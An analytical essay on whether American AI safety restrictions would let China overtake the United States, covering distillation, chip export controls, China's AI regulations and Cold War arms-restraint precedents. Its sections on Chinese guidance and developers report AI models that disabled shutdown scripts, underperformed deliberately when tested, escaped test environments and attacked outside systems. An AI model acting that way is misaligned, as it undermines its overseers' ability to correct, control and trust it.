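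The effect would probably not begin immediately. A developer that is six months behind can keep learning from models that American companies have already released, even if those companies train nothing new. It would run out of things to copy only as it came close to the American level. Dependence on copying therefore makes it harder for China to overtake the United States than to catch up with it. This supports Amodei's view that the United States can safely give up some of its lead, but China's dependence on copying would not stop the United States from losing most of it.

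The effect also depends on the kind of restriction. If a pause in training left every existing model on sale, Chinese developers could still distill the same models as before. A rule that delayed the release of finished models would deprive them of new ones to distill, and might slow China almost as much as it delayed American sales. Companies can also protect their models against distillation without slowing down. Anthropic strengthened its protections in October, and Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures.

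### What export controls have done

Chip export rules can change the size of the American lead far more than safety tests can. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. If nobody smuggled chips, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the United States also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, it would fall to about 2.

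These ratios cover only the computing power added in one year, so they would become differences in total computing power only if they lasted. The next table shows how much of the lead each change would remove if they did, using the formula above.

| Change | Ratio before and after | Loss if effective compute grows ninefold a year | Loss if it grows threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that cost 2 per cent | 10 to 9.8 | 3 days | 7 days |
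| Ten rules that cost 10 per cent each | 10 to 5 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | 31 to 10 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Large legal sales of chips to China | 10 to 2 | 9 months | 18 months |

Alexander uses such figures to accuse some opponents of safety rules of being inconsistent. David Sacks, for example, has resisted those rules because of China while working to loosen chip controls. Supporters of chip sales reply that controls push China to build its own industry, and that sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Alexander answers that China wants to make its own chips anyway and would use American ones until it could. He expects China to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Even if he is wrong about that, anyone who finds a few days' delay from testing intolerable ought to explain why a much larger possible loss from chip sales is acceptable.

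The existing controls have slowed China less than one might expect from the ratio of 31. When Alexander wrote, Chinese developers were mostly using American chips bought before the controls or smuggled in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They also rented chips in foreign data centres, which the rules on shipping chips to China did not prevent.

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set out to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) expected it to hurt Chinese companies that train models abroad. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data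 centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Exporters also need licences for nearly all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The permitted amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their maximum speed, these chips would take about six months to perform the number of operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of that size slowly, but not one of GPT-5's size, which would take more than five years. Linking several data centres would not get around the limit, because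 the rule counts them together. Officials will decide on licences case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect also depends on how many they grant.

In September, Mozilla placed Chinese models three to six months behind, and on 27 November Tom's Hardware reported that they might fall up to nine months behind. It cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare computing power. Both reports fit the claim that the controls work. But the nine-month figure is a forecast that also assumes the defences against distillation hold, and DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips. The new rule had been in force for only eight days by then, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a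 licence, so it is too early to say how much the rule has slowed China.

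## What limits China already puts on its own AI

Since 2022 the Chinese government has made AI developers register many of their services, test them and remove forbidden content, so Trump's remark that China has no guardrails is wrong. But a narrower version of his claim is easier to defend, because nearly all the binding rules apply to products that companies offer to the Chinese public, and no published rule limits how capable a model they may train.

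Chinese officials wrote most of these rules to control political content or protect consumers. The argument about China mainly concerns preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Officials have so far pursued that aim more through guidance than through law.

### The binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, is the main enforcer of these rules. It usually shares the work with other agencies, such as the industry ministry and the police.

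| Rules | In force from | Duties before or at launch | Duties afterwards | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Assess security; register within ten working days of launch | Let users turn off personal recommendations; avoid unfair pricing | Political content, consumer protection |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Assess security; register the algorithm | Check users' identities; label realistic fakes | Political content, consumer protection |
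| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess security; register the service | Remove illegal content, correct the model and report to officials | Political content |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | Build in visible labels and hidden metadata | Label AI-made content | Consumer protection |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Nothing new for AI | Nothing new for AI | Statement of policy |
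| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Assess security (in the draft) | Keep virtual partners away from minors | Consumer protection |

The first three sets of rules require a security assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. But the criterion is a service's political importance, so a model that only a few biologists used might not need an assessment, however dangerous it was.

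The 2023 measures on generative AI are the most demanding. Before launching a chatbot, a company has to send the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) its own test results and a list of the keywords it blocks. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime, and in practice it works like one, because a company cannot legally offer a chatbot to the public without registering it. The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

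A February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, sets out what the tests look for. It lists 31 risks under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. In a general passage, TC260 also asks companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but that is not one of the 31 risks. A model could therefore pass the tests and still be good at designing a pathogen.

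The April 2023 draft of the measures was stricter. It covered the development of generative AI products as well as their use, and would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final text, published three months later, requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. It also exempts research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public in China.

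This exemption is the part of the measures that matters most to the argument about China. A Chinese laboratory can train a model of any ability and use it internally, including to build the next model, without registering it. The people who worry most about a race expect the decisive progress to come from this kind of internal use.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, based on Reuters reporting, says that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the measures, and released several major products once the measures took effect. Beijing was therefore willing to delay Chinese products while American companies were already selling theirs. The same companies later came within months of the American frontier under a registration system that most American companies would find intolerable. They might have come closer without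 it, but their progress is some evidence against premise 1 as applied to rules that cover only release.

The later rules are narrower. The labelling measures require AI-generated content to carry a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, but the clause describes what the state will do, such as support research and improve risk monitoring. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, concludes in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* that the clause adds no new legal requirements.

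The rules on human-like services apply to chatbots that act as friends or partners. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft that would have made companies watch for signs of extreme distress and remind users to take a break after two hours. Companies would also have had to repeat the security assessment when they reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds depend on how many people use a product, whereas a rule against catastrophe would depend on what the model can do.

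The draft rules allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian agreed. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final rules ban virtual partners for minors but leave out some duties that companies would have struggled to carry out. With the rules about to take effect, the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

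### Enforcement

Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, describes a two-stage national campaign against the misuse of AI. Officials first targeted unregistered models and companies that neglected their duties on training data and labelling. They then targeted uses such as spreading rumours, making pornography and impersonating others.

The most detailed figures come from Shanghai, where the local regulator directed 15 large platforms to remove unregistered AI products and unauthorised copies of faces and voices. By June 2025 the platforms had removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and shut down over 2,700 AI agents. The same month, officials summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. The Shanghai figures are the authorities' own. They count enforcement actions, so they show that the rules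 are being enforced but not how many violations remained.

Penalties across China are mainly for harmful content and failure to register, according to Mondaq. None of the cases it describes concerns a model's ability to help build weapons or escape control. Fines are usually small. The 2022 rules on algorithms set a maximum of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is negligible for a large company. Losing access to the Chinese market is a much greater threat.

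TC260's guide to AI emergencies, published in September 2025, has similar priorities. It sorts incidents into four grades, and its examples of serious ones include grave violations of core socialist values and large data leaks. Companies should report such an incident immediately if, for instance, it affects more than 10,000 users. According to Concordia AI, the guide mentions the dangers of frontier AI only briefly.

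### Loss of control in official guidance

China's non-binding official documents are much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers than its binding rules are. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to CNA, the framework said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

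The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people may be unable to foresee or control its progress.

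Amodei gave almost the same two reasons for his call to slow down, published two days earlier, but TC260's framework does not propose slowing capability progress. It makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and recommends tolerance towards new technology, with controlled trials in which companies can make mistakes. It also promises timely measures against threats to human survival.

China's list of AI dangers is also broader than most Western ones. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework includes illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, and that it counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chip supplies. One reason for the breadth may be linguistic, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that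 translation doesn't fully explain the difference. It says that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its AI plans, and that parts of what the state calls safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

That criticism is fair, but the warnings about loss of control may still be sincere, because a party that wants to control everything has an obvious reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control.

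The frameworks could eventually become law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version was not binding but might preview technical standards and regulations. This has partly started to happen with *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. CNA reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and leaves the final decision to the user. The requirement to improve is weak because it sets no minimum standard for companies to meet.

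A mandatory national standard for the safety of agents would be stronger. China has started to draft one, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first in the world. It might resemble the scheme in an appendix to the third framework, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent would get its own identity and only the permissions it needed, and would have to ask a human before doing anything risky. Such a standard could prevent many accidents with products, but it would address a dangerous model inside a laboratory only if it covered internal use.

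Chinese experts disagree about how urgent these risks are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. Events in summer 2026 may have changed some minds. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get around their test environments and attack outside systems.

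### What Chinese developers do

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024, which included having specialists attack their models to find weaknesses. The Carnegie researcher Scott Singer, quoted by China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries, though this consensus was about promises. Chinese institutions also launched a body in February 2025 that presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, according to a second paper by Carnegie Endowment (2025), although its Chinese name describes it as a research network.

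Companies can have their models tested by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. Participation appears to be voluntary, since ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to register for this year's assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a newer version of the tests covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. That makes it more similar to Western institutes' tests than China's compulsory assessment is.

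Independent assessments of the Chinese companies are mostly unfavorable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D and Alibaba a D minus. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C plus, but Meta and xAI got the same D as DeepSeek and Zhipu. In the CAISI test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with nearly all jailbroken requests. The Chinese think tank's own tests found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

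Chinese developers' safety practices improved somewhat in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department and Moonshot restricted the use of its models for hacking. But in May, Concordia's tests of frontier models, including American ones, found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. American models had done the same, so this is more a shared problem than a specifically Chinese one.

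### Open weights and the October export rules

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which weakens every safeguard described so far. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its protections and run it out of regulators' sight. TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot fix every copy of an open model once a fault appears, though it also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot check their safeguards. The government did little about the risks of open models until the autumn of 2026. When Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was discussing limits with developers, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argued that Beijing already had the power to restrict open releases, and that its failure to do so suggested officials were not worried enough about the security risks.

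On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export rules for 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They gave the public a month to comment. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to send abroad the weights or core technology of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.
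- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first limit, since the largest took about a fifth as many operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The ministries also made companies register transfers of any listed technology immediately, before the rules were final.

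The draft would ban some exports completely. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists among them AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself. This is the clearest case of Chinese officials attaching a legal consequence to the abilities that safety researchers fear. However, the ban would only require the technology to stay in China. A company could still build a model that copies itself and use it there, where it would be no easier to control.

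The commerce ministry told reporters that the rules would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times. But the draft also restricts designs for chips and large computing clusters. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that these items carry no risk of misuse and that restricting them shows a concern with competitiveness. Foreigners could still use the most capable models over the internet, which would keep them dependent on a Chinese supplier. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst interviewed in Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, thinks Beijing is trying to balance competitiveness with security risks and control. This mix of motives seems more likely than either safety or competitiveness alone.

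The draft export rules may have little effect on open weights, because the government promises automatic licences for exports of open-source AI and exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. TC260 has also started to draft standards for the release and reuse of open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Those standards might eventually require companies to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights, something the export draft would not do.

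### What the rules leave out

None of these rules restricts training. The generative AI measures exempt research, and the October draft counts training operations only to decide what may leave the country. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, so it probably doesn't expect a limit on their size. Chinese regulators sometimes give companies unpublished instructions, so a secret limit is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Since early 2026, government policy has been to spread AI into every industry as fast as possible.

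Ethical review is the nearest thing China has to a control on AI research. Mondaq describes a draft from August 2025 under which some AI projects would need both an initial review and approval from outside experts. These include systems that guide public opinion, merge humans with machines, or make decisions with a high degree of autonomy. Reviewers could in principle use the last category to examine a dangerous project before it began. But the published concerns are mainly bias, reliability and record-keeping, and case-by-case review does not set a limit on capability.

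A general AI law could fill the gap, but China has repeatedly postponed one. The government announced plans for a law in 2023, and scholars wrote their own drafts. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two of these drafts, both with special requirements for systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only further research. In May the government said that it would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 bills the government planned to submit. In November the government was still promising to go faster, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed that China had no national law devoted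 to AI.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and no binding Chinese rule does the same. Opponents of SB 53 can therefore truthfully say that China has not matched it. But China does restrict its developers, and in one way more than the United States does, because it requires companies to get a government office's approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

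### Domestic reasons and foreign examples

China adopted its main AI rules without waiting for other countries. Its measures on generative AI took effect a year before the European Union's AI Act entered into force, and the United States has never had a federal equivalent, so China cannot have been matching laws already in force in either place. The contents of the rules also point to domestic motives, because a government that censors newspapers and websites had its own reasons to censor chatbots.

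China's willingness to act first has limits. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the CAC had become much more cautious about binding rules since 2023 and preferred to work through TC260's frameworks. The rules on human-like services are an exception, and they address a harm to Chinese users. Officials have mostly chosen guidance where a rule might slow the whole industry.

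Foreign events have had some influence. The third framework's examples of misbehaving models come from industry reports, and Wang's warning in September came seven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The export draft also uses a foreign threshold. According to ChinaTalk, its limit of 10²⁶ operations is the same as in Biden's executive order and SB 53, and the commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. But Biden's order was no longer in force by then, and Chinese officials used the number for a different purpose. Chinese officials appear to learn from foreign accidents and definitions, but none of these examples is a clear case of China restricting its developers because another country had restricted its own.

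This record is therefore weak evidence for or against premise 2. It shows that Beijing will accept product delays when it sees a danger to itself, even without an American example, but not how it would respond to an American restriction on frontier development, because there has never been one to match. An American testing law would be the easiest to copy, since the CAC could add questions about weapons and loss of control to an assessment companies already have to pass. Matching a pause would require Beijing to regulate the research it chose to exempt in 2023.

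## When rivals have matched one side's restraint

There is no American limit on frontier AI to learn from, so evidence about premise 2 has to come from other technologies. Several times during and after the Cold War, a government gave up a weapon or a kind of weapons test before its rivals had agreed to do the same. Some rivals followed within days and others took years. Several refused, and one signed a treaty but secretly broke it.

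### Osgood's proposal

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a theory of such moves in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a series of threats, each provoked by the last, and thought one side's restraint could prompt the other's in the same way. He called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

The Harvard arms control scholar Matthew Bunn summarises Osgood's strategy in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). One state begins with a conciliatory step that it can take without much risk and can reverse, but that is large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. If the rival does nothing, the first state reverses its step and has lost little. Osgood wanted the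 first state to announce its steps in advance and invite a reply, but not to make the first step conditional on getting one.

Under Osgood's proposal, the first state restrains itself before either side has promised anything, rather than promising restraint if the other side does the same. The grim trigger strategy in repeated games can preserve joint restraint that already exists, but Osgood was writing about two countries that were already racing and needed a way to stop.

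In October 1961 Osgood told Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard, that the habits of the arms race gave some hope because the great powers were "geared toward response", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). But six weeks earlier the Soviet Union had ended a joint halt to nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years, and two weeks after his talk it set off the largest bomb in history.

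### The test moratorium of 1958

The Soviet Union had started that halt by announcing on 31 March 1958 that it would unilaterally stop all nuclear tests. It gave up little at first, since it had just finished a test series and the United States was about to begin one.

Outsiders could detect large explosions in the atmosphere, but not always small ones underground. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, describe a conference in Geneva that summer at which experts from both sides studied the problem. The experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

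The United States continued testing for several months. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished their report, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September because the Americans had not stopped, and all three countries hurried through some last tests. By early November, about seven months after the Soviet announcement, all three had stopped.

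Eisenhower's reasons were partly self-interested. He and his secretary of state thought that refusing to halt nuclear tests would make America look like a warmonger. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told the White House that it expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958. A joint halt would preserve that lead. Opponents replied that the Soviet Union would cheat. Edward Teller, who ran one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued that it could muffle underground explosions. When another official complained about the decision, Eisenhower said that the alternative offered nothing but an arms race "into the indefinite future".

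The halt in nuclear testing lasted 34 months. Talks on making it permanent stalled over inspections, partly because of an American mistake. In early 1959 Washington announced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The data overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy prevented anyone from discovering the error for years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, resisted inspectors because, he later wrote, they would have discovered how weak his country was.

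The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. According to the Office of the Historian's *58. Editorial Note*, an official American record, Washington had learned of the announcement beforehand from intelligence and had its own statement ready within two hours. The Soviet tests began on 1 September and included an explosion of more than 50 megatons, according to a Hoover Institution history. Neither side had signed a treaty, and Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. But the Soviet Union had clearly prepared during the halt. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed until the following spring to resume atmospheric tests.

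This case partly supports both sides of the argument. The Soviet Union matched one-sided restraint for long enough to matter, then used the halt to prepare a surprise. The surprise gave it no lasting advantage, because the United States could catch up within months.

### Kennedy's speech

Kennedy tried a smaller step. At American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He kept the right to test underground, so American weapons development could continue. Compliance was easy to check because aircraft can collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric test far from the test site.

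According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russia relations, Kennedy's aides had informally consulted the Soviet government before the speech. Moscow, which had not tested in the atmosphere since December, made no formal promise in return but did not test either. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. By late July they and Britain had agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They later announced parallel cuts in the production of material for bombs. Bunn also lists reductions in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe.

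Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and he treats the episode as a success for the strategy. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called it "the Kennedy experiment", but there is no comparison case to show what would have happened without it. Burr and Montford show that many other pressures favoured a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had been exchanging secret messages. Washington had proposed a treaty of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev had refused each time, so something changed his mind in the early summer of 1963. He praised the speech warmly, but he also wanted to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling, and to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The speech probably helped him to accept a treaty that he had other reasons to want.

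American generals opposed the test ban with an argument similar to today's argument about China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the United States could achieve or maintain superiority only by testing energetically "in all environments". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, answered that the country would be in more danger without a treaty than with one. The chiefs eventually supported the treaty on conditions that included more monitoring and continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

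The treaty is still in force. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but the arms race continued through underground testing, which became routine. Underground tests on both sides sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, possibly in breach of the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) indicate that an informal understanding spared both governments public criticism over these leaks.

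China and France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China regarded it as hypocrisy by states that had already completed hundreds of tests, and suspected, correctly, that it was partly aimed at China's own weapons programme. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union, which matched each other's restraint, were roughly comparable in strength, while states that had only just begun saw the treaty as a limit that would keep them behind.

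### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. He ordered the destruction of existing stocks, which took until the early 1970s. His advisers thought the United States would lose little, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that further research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

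The United States could show that it had destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, but no government could easily prove that it had no secret laboratory. Vaccine and weapons research use much of the same equipment.

The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but it dropped this demand in 1971. The following year it matched Nixon's restraint on paper by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors.

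Around the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was planning a much larger secret programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992.

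The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is the strongest historical support for people who expect a rival to promise restraint and cheat. The American Enterprise Institute used it to argue against the AI pause proposed in 2023. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later gave one reason for the cheating. Although Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was real, Alibek and his colleagues had assumed that he was lying and that the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully.

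The American renunciation has nevertheless lasted for more than half a century, and the secret Soviet programme never produced a visible advantage over a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States could tolerate unmatched restraint because it did not depend on the weapon it gave up. Someone who expects superintelligence to outweigh every other source of power can fairly object that a rival's cheating on AI restrictions would do far more harm.

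### Gorbachev stops alone

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Its only remaining tests were underground, since the 1963 treaty had ended the others.

Seismometers could detect most of these tests, and Gorbachev also offered inspections. Time reported that he wrote to President Ronald Reagan in December, saying American inspectors could come to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. The offer was vague, but earlier Soviet leaders had nearly always refused to let foreigners inspect sensitive military sites. In 1986 a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

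The United States refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. In March 1986 a White House spokesman said that nuclear weapons remained "an important element of our deterrent force", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. In August a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in America's security interests, according to the same newspaper's *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). Officials also said that a moratorium would be hard to verify and that they needed tests for Reagan's planned missile defence system.

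Gorbachev repeatedly extended the Soviet halt on nuclear testing. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, he moved the deadline from the end of 1985 to March 1986, then promised not to resume testing until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced the end of the halt the next day, but after the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month Gorbachev extended it to August, and in August he extended it to January 1987.

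Analysts at FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev's August speech was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. They also noted that Gorbachev worked hard to justify the halt to his own public. He admitted that citizens were writing to him with worries about national security.

In December five senior officials, including the defence minister, secretly proposed ending the halt. Their memorandum, Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counts 23 American tests during the halt. A public Soviet statement ten days later said 24, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The officials wanted to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and at about the earlier rate, to keep the goodwill the halt had won abroad. They also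 wanted to offer to stop again whenever the United States did. The United States tested in early February and the Soviet Union later that month.

This is the clearest case of a rival that did not match the other side's restraint, and it also gives some evidence of how much harm unmatched restraint does. The five officials wrote that *further* abstention "might cause harm to our security", but did not claim that the first sixteen months had caused any. They had a reason not to criticise Gorbachev's policy, but they were writing in secret and arguing for its end, so they also had a reason to mention any damage. An AI laboratory that stopped training for as long would fall much further behind than a country that had thousands of tested warheads and could go without new ones for a while.

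### The 1991 withdrawals

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. He challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded eight days later with comparable measures. Bush announced more in January 1992, and Yeltsin answered the next day.

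These were the kind of steps Osgood had proposed, although much larger, and the governments took them without negotiating a treaty. With no inspections either, each had to rely mostly on the other's word.

Both sides were giving up weapons they had begun to see as a burden. According to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, a study by the American Joint Staff had found that nuclear artillery was expensive, troublesome and, because ordinary weapons had become so accurate, largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff still strongly opposed getting rid of it. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 also made Bush worry about who would control Soviet weapons if the country fell apart. Gorbachev shared this worry, and his government had much less money than Bush's.

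According to Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the American nuclear stockpile shrank by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history. Most of the withdrawn American weapons never returned. American officials later accused Russia of failing to finish its share of the reductions, but without inspections nobody could settle whether it had. Sokov and Potter (2018), reviewing the episode in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, described the whole structure of nuclear reductions between the two countries as unravelling.

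Gorbachev's reply also included a new one-year halt to nuclear testing. This time the United States followed. Congress imposed a temporary halt in October 1992, and President Bill Clinton extended it the next year. The offer resembled the one Reagan had rejected in 1985, and seismometers could verify it about as well. The main difference was that the Cold War had ended and the United States no longer thought it needed many new types of warhead. This suggests that Reagan refused more because of what the United States wanted from testing than because of doubts about verification.

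### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The United States gave up little, since it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008 and could still develop such missiles and test them without hitting anything. Compliance is easy to check because many countries can track the debris from a destructive test.

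More than thirty countries joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Nearly all were American allies or partners, and most had no such missile. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly supported the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia voting against. Chinese diplomats objected that the pledge restricted a kind of test the United States no longer needed and did not limit its other space weapons. They preferred a treaty drafted by China and Russia, which the United States considered impossible to verify.

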